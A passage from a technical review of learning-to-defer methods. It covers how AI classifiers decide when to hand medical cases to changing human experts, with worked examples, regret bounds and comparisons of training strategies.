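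The bound also assumes that a single fixed rule minimises the surrogate loss on every case. This can hold if scans fall into a few types and the inputs include both the type and who is on duty. It will rarely hold exactly for real images, and any departure from it adds a term to the bound that may grow in proportion to the number of cases.

The faster √T rate requires an even stronger condition. The best action must account for at least 1 − 1/√T of the total value of all actions, or 99% over 10,000 cases, where an action's value is one minus its expected cost. For a label, this is its chance of being correct, and for an expert who is free to consult, it is the expert's accuracy. The labels' values always add up to one, so if a radiologist is right 90% of the time, the total is 1.9 and no action can account for more than 53% of it. Over 10,000 cases, the condition can hold only if the available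 experts are right about 1% of the time or less, so the faster rate applies only where deferring is practically useless. Dang and colleagues call the condition a theoretical regime and don't claim that their experiments meet it.

### Experiments with drifting availability and accuracy

The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. Dang and colleagues tested the system on 100,000 news articles from Reuters4 with three simulated experts, each always right on two of the four classes and guessing on the others. Each expert was available for about 70% of the articles at first. This share then drifted randomly, while the experts' specialities gradually moved to other classes. The system's accuracy rose over the run, its loss stayed steady, and the experts were usually right on the articles it sent them. The system must have followed the changing specialities at least to some extent.

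In a synthetic task with six classes, the system learned to rarely consult one of its three experts, who always guessed at random. The system's accuracy fell slightly when the experts were sometimes unavailable. The Reuters4 tests used a different update method from the one in the theorems, and both the Reuters4 and synthetic tests used a different exploration schedule, so they don't measure how quickly the version covered by the theorems learns.

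Another test used human labels from CIFAR-10H, with added errors that made each of three experts much better on some classes than on others. The experts' skills and availability stayed fixed, and the AI worked from distorted photographs. The learned system labeled 65.2% of the images correctly, compared with 61.5% for a simple rule that used the AI's label when the AI was at least 50% confident and otherwise picked an expert at random.

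The deferral rates show that this gain came from choosing well between experts, since the learned system had almost stopped using the AI. It deferred about 95% of the images, and the reported accuracies imply that it was right on only about one in seven of those it kept, barely better than guessing among ten classes. The simple alternative kept about 45% of the images and was right on roughly 88% of them. If the learned system had also kept the images on which the AI was confident, these figures suggest that its overall accuracy might have reached about 77%.

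### Learning about one expert from another

In Dang and colleagues' system, a deferral shows only how one expert performed, not how the others would have. But experts' performance may change together. For example, a new scanner might make images harder to read for every radiologist in the hospital.

Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, use such links in L2D-SLDS, a method that forecasts numbers instead of choosing labels. At each step, the system issues its own forecast or pays a fee for an expert's. It later receives the true value in either case, but never the forecasts of experts it did not consult.

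The method measures every forecast against a simple reference, such as the last known value, and models the difference as

expert's difference from the reference = shared factor + expert's own factor + noise

The shared factor affects experts to different degrees. Both kinds of factor change over time, and the current regime determines how they change. One regime might be ordinary demand and another a sudden surge in which some forecasters become unreliable. The system can't observe factors or regimes directly, so it estimates both. It fits the model on an archive of every available expert's forecast and the true value, then keeps updating its estimates once it is in use.

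Suppose two forecasters predict how many scans will arrive tomorrow. Before consulting either, the system's uncertainty about each forecast has a variance of 16, and the covariance between the two forecasts is 12. It consults the first, whose forecast is four scans higher than expected. Its estimate of the second forecast then rises by

(12 / 16) × 4 = 3 scans

and the variance of that estimate falls to 16 − 12² / 16 = 7. The typical error falls from 4 scans to about 2.6, although nobody consulted the second forecaster.

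This partly solves the problem of the underrated expert, because the system can revise its estimate of an expert without consulting them. It works only for changes that also appear in the true values or in other experts' forecasts. If one radiologist returns from training with a new skill, the system cannot detect it from her colleagues' results.

To decide whether to consult someone, the system calculates the expected squared error of the expert's forecast and adds the fee:

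(expert's mean − true mean)² + expert's variance + true variance − 2 · covariance + fee

Suppose the system's own forecast has an expected squared error of 9, equal to the variance of the true value, and an expert's forecasts have the same mean and variance as the true value. If the expert's forecasts are unrelated to the true value, consulting the expert gives an error of 9 + 9 = 18, twice the system's own. If their covariance with the true value is 8, the error is 18 − 2 × 8 = 2, and consulting is worth any fee below 9 − 2 = 7.

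The system always takes the action with the lowest expected loss and never explores on purpose. This can work because the system receives the true value at every step and the archive already shows how the experts compare. Montreuil and colleagues tested the system against eight bandit methods on three real time series, with four regression models as the experts. The table shows squared error plus fees.

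| Dataset | L2D-SLDS | Best bandit method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 0.954 | 0.966 | 1.2% |
| Jena | 2.502 | 2.768 | 9.6% |
| Melbourne | 2.321 | 2.360 | 1.7% |

In Delhi, where each consultation had a fee, the system consulted an expert in only eight of 472 steps. In Jena and Melbourne, consulting was free and the system always consulted, so those results show how well it chose between experts. In a further test on Jena that varied the fee, the share of steps with a consultation fell from 100% with no fee to 61% at a fee of 0.8 and zero at 6.4. L2D-SLDS had the lowest cost at every fee except the highest, where it tied with the best alternatives.

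When Montreuil and colleagues added deliberate exploration to the same model, the cost on Jena rose from 2.50 to 2.77 with one method and to 3.07 with another. Modelling hidden regimes reduced the cost by 43% on synthetic data that switched between regimes, but raised it by about 2% on data that didn't. When the researchers withdrew experts for a time and then brought them back, keeping an absent expert's estimate up to date gave a cost of 2.906 on Jena, barely better than the 2.915 from resetting it.

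An expert whose answers are usually wrong can still be useful if the errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. If it is 5 degrees too high with a remaining variance of 1, its squared error is 26 before correction and 1 after. Early in the run, the expert looks worse than it could be because the system hasn't learned the correction, and the system never will learn it if it stops asking. The paper's method takes this unfinished learning into account when choosing whom to consult. On four test streams, it had lower costs than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. Correcting a human expert's answers in this way would mean overruling the person who was supposed to make the decision.

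### Comparison with rules that change over time

Low regret means only that a system did nearly as well as the rule it is compared with, and that rule may be poor. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of the hard scans throughout, while the radiologist is right on 90% during the first half of the run and 60% during the second. If the inputs don't include the date, the best fixed rule is to let the AI read everything, which gets 80% right. Switching from the radiologist to the AI halfway would get 85%, so a system that gets 80% has no regret against the fixed rule but misses the five percentage points it could have gained by adapting.

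Dang and colleagues compare their system with the best fixed rule. The inputs may include the time, so a fixed rule can follow a regular schedule, but not every unexpected change. They explain that they can't allow any rule as the comparison because, if the correct labels were random, a rule that could change freely with every case could match them all, and no learning system could do as well. A middle option is a separate rule for each combination of available experts, but there are 1,024 possible combinations of ten experts.

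L2D-SLDS uses a more demanding comparison. Its regret grows roughly as √T against an ideal decision-maker who may switch actions at every step but has only the information available to the system. But the proof requires either a candidate model that is exactly right or models whose errors shrink as the planned run gets longer. The model's basic parameters also stay fixed after training, so a kind of change that never occurred in the archive could break the guarantee. The system can add a new expert without retraining the rest of the model, but someone has to supply starting values for that person's skills.

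### Waiting for the correct answer

Dang and colleagues' algorithm and L2D-SLDS receive each result before the next decision. This is realistic for a daily forecast, but not for breast screening. A hospital that needs two years of follow-up to confirm a healthy result, and handles 1,000 scans a day for 250 working days a year, would make decisions on 500,000 scans before it could confirm the first healthy result.

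Early results would also be misleading, because most would come from women the hospital had recalled. In the standard reading of the Córdoba trial, radiologists recalled 4.8% of women and found cancer in 0.63%, so about 13% of recalled women had cancer. An online system that learned only from these results would treat the radiologists as wrong 87% of the time, although about 95% of all their decisions were right. A hospital could use a second radiologist's opinion as a provisional answer, but the system would then learn to favour radiologists who agree with their colleagues.

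### Exploration with patients

In Dang and colleagues' algorithm, exploration can mean giving a patient a random label. With three possible actions, the system would choose at random for about 15,000 of the first million scans. It would report about 5,000 of these as normal and 5,000 as suspicious, whatever they showed. If 0.7% of the women had cancer, about 35 of the women it cleared at random would have it, which no screening programme could justify.

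A hospital doesn't need random labels, because it can score the AI's label on every scan with a known answer. It needs exploration only to learn about the radiologist, so it could replace the random labels with extra deferrals to her. These would make up 1.5% of the million scans, and the hospital could avoid acting on her weaker answers by recording the extra ones only as an audit. *Online Decision Mediation*, by Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, notes that fully autonomous decisions are often ethically unacceptable in clinical diagnosis. In its setting, a person decides first, and the system accepts the decision, replaces it or asks an expert.

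L2D-SLDS avoids deliberate exploration, which makes it attractive for medicine. But it needs an archive in which the experts have judged the same cases, and most hospitals don't have several radiologists read every scan.

### When experts react to the learning system

All of these guarantees assume consulting experts doesn't change how they perform. Dang and colleagues fix the sequences of cases, availability and expert costs before the algorithm makes its random choices. L2D-SLDS assumes that a consultation affects only what the system observes. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil and colleagues call this assumption non-intervention and compare it to a forecast that doesn't affect the weather. The assumption is reasonable for their forecasting models, but not for a radiologist who tires as the AI sends her more scans.

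In the earlier example of hard scans, a system that defers half of them would have no regret, because the radiologist and the AI are then equally accurate and every fixed rule would seem to score the same. Yet deferring only a quarter would get more scans right. The usual definition of regret doesn't count this loss because it is calculated as if her accuracy would have been the same under any other rule.

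Exploring one scan at a time wouldn't reveal the better split either, since a single extra deferral hardly changes her workload. Varying the share of deferred scans from week to week could reveal it, but a year has only 52 weeks to compare, and her accuracy might drift for other reasons.

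## Fitting one expert closely or holding up across many

Most of the methods so far adapt the deferral rule to a changing expert, but a hospital also has to decide what kind of classifier to pair with that rule. A classifier built around one radiologist's weaknesses may work best with her but poorly with her successor. One that is equally good on every kind of scan is somewhat less accurate now but easier to pair with someone else.

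### The argument for tailoring the AI

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, argue for tailoring. They start from the premise that people and AI make different mistakes and that people's mistakes follow a pattern. They found such a pattern in CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph-node images in which pathologists look for breast cancer that has spread. Over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region that held 10% of the images, and two measurable features were enough to identify that region.

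The next premise is that an AI has limited capacity. When training data are scarce, developers have to keep the model simple, and a simple model can often improve on some cases only by getting worse on others. The last premise is that the AI's answer isn't used in cases the person decides, so its accuracy there is wasted. It follows that the AI should specialise in the cases where the person is weak.

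To achieve this, Wilder and colleagues train the AI and the deferral rule together. For each case x, the rule outputs a number q(x) between 0 and 1, and the training loss scores the blended answer

q(x) · person's answer + (1 − q(x)) · AI's answer

plus a charge for the person's time. When q(x) is close to 1, the AI's answer hardly affects the blend, so training concentrates on the other cases.

They compared this with training the AI alone and adding a rule afterwards. On galaxy images, one version of joint training reduced the team's loss (its errors plus a penalty for consulting people) by an average of 39% with the simplest network and 9% with larger ones. On the lymph-node images, the reduction fell from 4.5% to almost nothing as the network grew, but when a missed cancer counted double, it was still 1.7% for the largest network. The benefit of tailoring therefore depends heavily on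 how limited the network's capacity is.

On the lymph-node images, joint training reduced the AI's error rate from 29% to zero in the region with most of the pathologists' errors, but the AI made more errors on images that the pathologists judged almost perfectly. The team's loss fell by only 2%. The collection has just 127 images with pathologists' answers, so the AI's improvement in that region probably amounts to about four images.

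The researchers drew each human answer in that test from a panel of pathologists. The AI therefore adapted to weaknesses the panel shared, and many of these would remain if one pathologist replaced another. This is better evidence for tailoring an AI to a profession than to an individual.

### What happens when the AI has to take over

Leitão and colleagues object that specialising removes the fallback, as in the earlier example of an absent reviewer. A change of expert can cause the same problem. Suppose a general AI is right on 85% of cases in both groups, while a specialised one is right on 95% in group A and 60% in group B. The first radiologist is right on 80% in A and 90% in B, so either AI should decide the cases in A and defer those in B to her. Then a new expert, who is right on 70% in both groups, replaces her.

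| Who is on duty | Team with general AI | Team with specialised AI |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| New expert, old deferral rule | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| New expert, relearned deferral rule | 85% | 82.5% |
| Nobody | 85% | 77.5% |

Under the old rule, the specialised AI keeps its five-point lead because it still decides only group A. Relearning the rule adds 7.5 points with the general AI, which takes over group B, but nothing with the specialised AI, which is even worse on group B than the new expert. Specialising does harm only when the AI has to take over the human's cases, and a hospital with a highly specialised AI may gain little from an adaptive deferral rule.

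If the hospital relearns the deferral rule each time the expert changes, the specialised AI is 5 points ahead with the first radiologist and 2.5 points behind with the new expert. Specialising therefore gives better results on average unless the new expert is on duty more than two-thirds of the time.

The result also depends on how good the new expert is at group B. The specialised AI gains 10 points on group A, so it stays ahead of the general AI as long as the new expert is right on more than 75% of group B. The worst successor is someone with the same strengths as the AI. The replacement in the earlier example, who was right on 95% of group A and 60% of group B, would reach 90% with the general AI but only 77.5% with the specialised one. Specialising would then give better results overall only if she worked less than about 29% of the time.

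The real benefit and risk are both probably smaller than in this example. Wilder and colleagues' lymph-node AI gained far less from specialising, when it used the larger network, than the AI in the example does.

Specialising can also do harm while the expert stays the same, if the system shows her its predictions. Leitão and colleagues point out that a specialised AI has no useful advice on the cases it defers. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, add that bad advice on the cases people feel sure about can reduce their trust in the AI on the others. In their model, if the AI disagrees with a person on 30% of the cases that person feels sure about, the person follows its advice on only 70% of the rest.

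Amin and colleagues propose keeping two AIs, one that agrees with people where they are confident and one that is accurate where they are not, and choosing between them case by case. In simulations based on real people's accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI and 6% over a single AI trained for the team's performance. The person made every final decision in this setting. A deferral system could similarly keep a general and a specialised AI and choose between them according to who is on duty, though the hospital would have to test and maintain both.

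### Training the classifier first

Two-stage training first makes the classifier as accurate as possible on all cases, then keeps it fixed and trains the deferral rule. Joint, or one-stage, training fits both at once, as Wilder and colleagues do. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues worked out how much accuracy two-stage training can lose in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022).

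Their answer depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. If the classifiers have dimension d and the deferral rules have dimension k, then with two labels and unlimited data, the loss in the worst case is

at least 1 / (d + 1) and at most k / d

where the upper limit holds for the most suitable families of that size. With d = 9, there is always some combination of cases and expert for which two-stage training loses 10 points or more. With d = 999 and k = 10, the lower limit falls to 0.1 points and the upper limit to about 1 point. Image networks are usually far more flexible than this, so a developer may be able to train one without knowing anything about the expert. In Charusaie and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the lead of joint training also shrank as the network grew.

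Two-stage training can also use more data, because its first stage needs only the correct answers, while standard joint training learns only from cases the expert has judged. When the simulated expert had judged only a small share of the images, two-stage training produced the more accurate team.

The second stage still needs the expert's answers. Charusaie and colleagues suggest asking her only about cases where the remaining plausible descriptions of her weaknesses disagree. Halving the target error then adds a roughly fixed number of questions, whereas with randomly chosen cases it would roughly quadruple the total. But the guarantee assumes that the case alone determines whether she is right, so it doesn't cover a radiologist who is right on a random 90% of group B.

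A fixed classifier also avoids retraining, which *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* describes as prohibitive for some modern models. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) gives surrogate losses with consistency guarantees for the second stage.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* compares these approaches on images of skin lesions, with nine simulated experts whose accuracy ranged from 14% to 80%. The table gives the results for ResNet-18, a standard network. The joint method in the second and third rows is a multi-expert version of the one-vs-all approach.

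| Method | Team accuracy | Cases deferred | Answers needed per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 81.2% | None | None |
| Joint training from scratch | 84.5% | 25% | 8,000 |
| Joint method, starting from a trained classifier | 89.2% | 15% | 8,000 |
| Fixed classifier, no trained rule | 89.6% | 39% | 840 |

In the third row, the classifier kept learning and its own accuracy rose by about four to five points, so the row does not test two-stage training alone. The last row is more informative because the classifier stays fixed. The method there does about as well with roughly a tenth of the answers, although it uses the experts more. The trained methods can still do better when they have many expert answers. On CIFAR-10H, the strongest one reliably did better once it had somewhere between 11,000 and 18,000 answers per expert.

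Of the 840 answers, 700 were used to tune how readily the AI defers, so a new expert might need to supply only the other 140. That gives 20 answers for each of the seven kinds of lesion, which is enough to tell a strong expert from a weak one but not to distinguish two similar ones. The design suggests that adding people is easy, but the experiments kept the same experts throughout and so did not test staff turnover.

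A little evidence comes from experts who change. In Zhang and colleagues' test with the steepest fatigue, a two-stage method performed best among those that FALCON beat.

### Separate scores for the AI and each expert

A system can also keep the classifier and the experts apart within one training run. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate gives each label and the option to defer a share of a total of one, and when there are several experts, each expert gets a separate share. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that this arrangement distorts training as the number of experts grows.

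Suppose the best label has a probability of 0.7 and every expert is right with probability 0.9. With one expert, the ideal shares are 0.37 for the label and 0.47 for the expert. With eight such experts, they are 0.09 for the label and 0.11 for each expert. The correct decision is the same, but the difference the network has to learn is about four times smaller. If six of the eight experts get a case right, that case also gets seven times its normal weight in training. Such cases tend to be easy, and the choice of expert matters least for them.

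One earlier correction rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. This removes the extra weight but lowers the scores of the other experts who were right, so the system may stop using a specialist in rare cases. Montreuil and colleagues instead give the labels one set of shares and each expert a separate score that estimates that expert's chance of being right. In their comparison, only this method stayed stable as the number of experts grew, and on all three real datasets it did better than the classifier alone.

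If each expert has a separate score, a hospital could presumably delete a departing radiologist's score and train one for her successor without changing the others. However, the reported results are for larger groups of experts, not for groups in which experts were replaced.

### Four policies for a changing staff

Suppose the first radiologist and the expert who is right on 70% of all cases each work half the time, and the hospital can use either the general or the specialised AI.

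| Policy | First radiologist | New expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI and rule for each expert | 92.5% | 85% | 88.75% |
| General AI, with the rule adapted to each expert | 87.5% | 85% | 86.25% |
| One AI and rule for the average expert | 92.5% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| One AI and rule with the highest guaranteed accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A separate system for each expert is the most accurate, but it needs the most data, and the hospital has to start again with every newcomer. Fine-tuning an existing system reduces the work. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) credits Raman and Yee with personalising deferral this way in 2021. Even so, a separate system makes most sense for someone who will stay for years.

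If the hospital uses a general AI with an adapted rule, it needs a newcomer's answers only to adapt the rule. L2D-Pop and its successors can do this from a small context set, and online learning can keep updating the rule. This policy has a lower average in the table because it uses the general AI when the first radiologist is on duty. In practice the loss may be small, because joint training helps little when the network is flexible.

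The average-expert policy needs answers from many people, who can each judge different cases. It needs none from the newcomer and doesn't need to know who is on duty. In this example, the average expert is right on 80% of group B, so the best single choice is to use the specialised AI and always defer B. But if the newcomer is the expert who is right on 95% of A and 60% of B, that system would score 77.5% with her, when 90% is possible. The simulation by Tailor and colleagues showed the same weakness. An average rule is a sensible default for similar colleagues or for a newcomer's first few cases.

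### Planning for the worst plausible expert

A hospital that wants the highest guaranteed accuracy would choose the last policy in the table, which achieves 85% whoever is on duty because the general AI decides everything. This policy gets no benefit from the first radiologist, so it falls 7.5 points short of what the hospital could achieve with that expert. A hospital could instead try to limit its worst-case regret, the largest such shortfall across the experts. It would then choose the specialised AI with group B always deferred, whose largest shortfall is 2.5 points, with the new expert.

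The choice also depends on which experts the hospital considers plausible. If the list includes the radiologist who is right on 95% of A and 60% of B, the specialised system falls 12.5 points short with her. The general AI alone never falls more than 7.5 points short, so it becomes the better choice under the regret standard too.

The evidence for worst-case training comes from ad hoc teamwork, a field that studies how artificial agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) treat training as a game in which an opponent keeps changing the mix of partners to make the agent do badly. An agent that solves the game for accuracy or reward does at least as well with any other mix of the same partners as with the worst one. On tasks that included simulated cooking, their agents were more robust than agents trained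 on a fixed, even mix. They recommend guaranteeing a minimum result when falling below it is unacceptable, as in surgery, and limiting regret when the aim is to stay close to the best achievable result.

Nobody seems to have tested this approach on deferral to people. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, a 2026 thesis summary by Montreuil, uses "robust" mainly for protection against manipulated inputs, and lists adapting to experts who come and go as ongoing work. A worst-case rule would need a separate record of answers for each kind of expert the hospital wants to prepare for, since pooling the answers hides how poorly the weakest experts perform. A new expert would not have to supply any answers, but the guarantee would cover her only if she resembled someone in the records or a mix of them.

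The list also has to exclude incompetent experts. If it included someone who was right 1% of the time, the policy with the highest guaranteed accuracy would never defer. *ROTATE* (2025), another method for ad hoc teamwork, searches for the worst case only among competent partners. A hospital could do the same by requiring every radiologist to pass an assessment before the system defers to her.

Without a restriction like this, a useful guarantee may be impossible. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider fixed strategies for turning agents' well-calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. Unless such a strategy essentially always follows the same agent, it will sometimes do worse than the least accurate agent. The outdated rule in the two-group example similarly did worse than either reader alone.

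Their result does allow one form of collaboration with a guarantee, in which one agent corrects only the other's obvious errors. A hospital that has a reliable AI but knows little about a new radiologist could at first let her overrule the AI only when its mistake is obvious, then defer more to her as her record grows.
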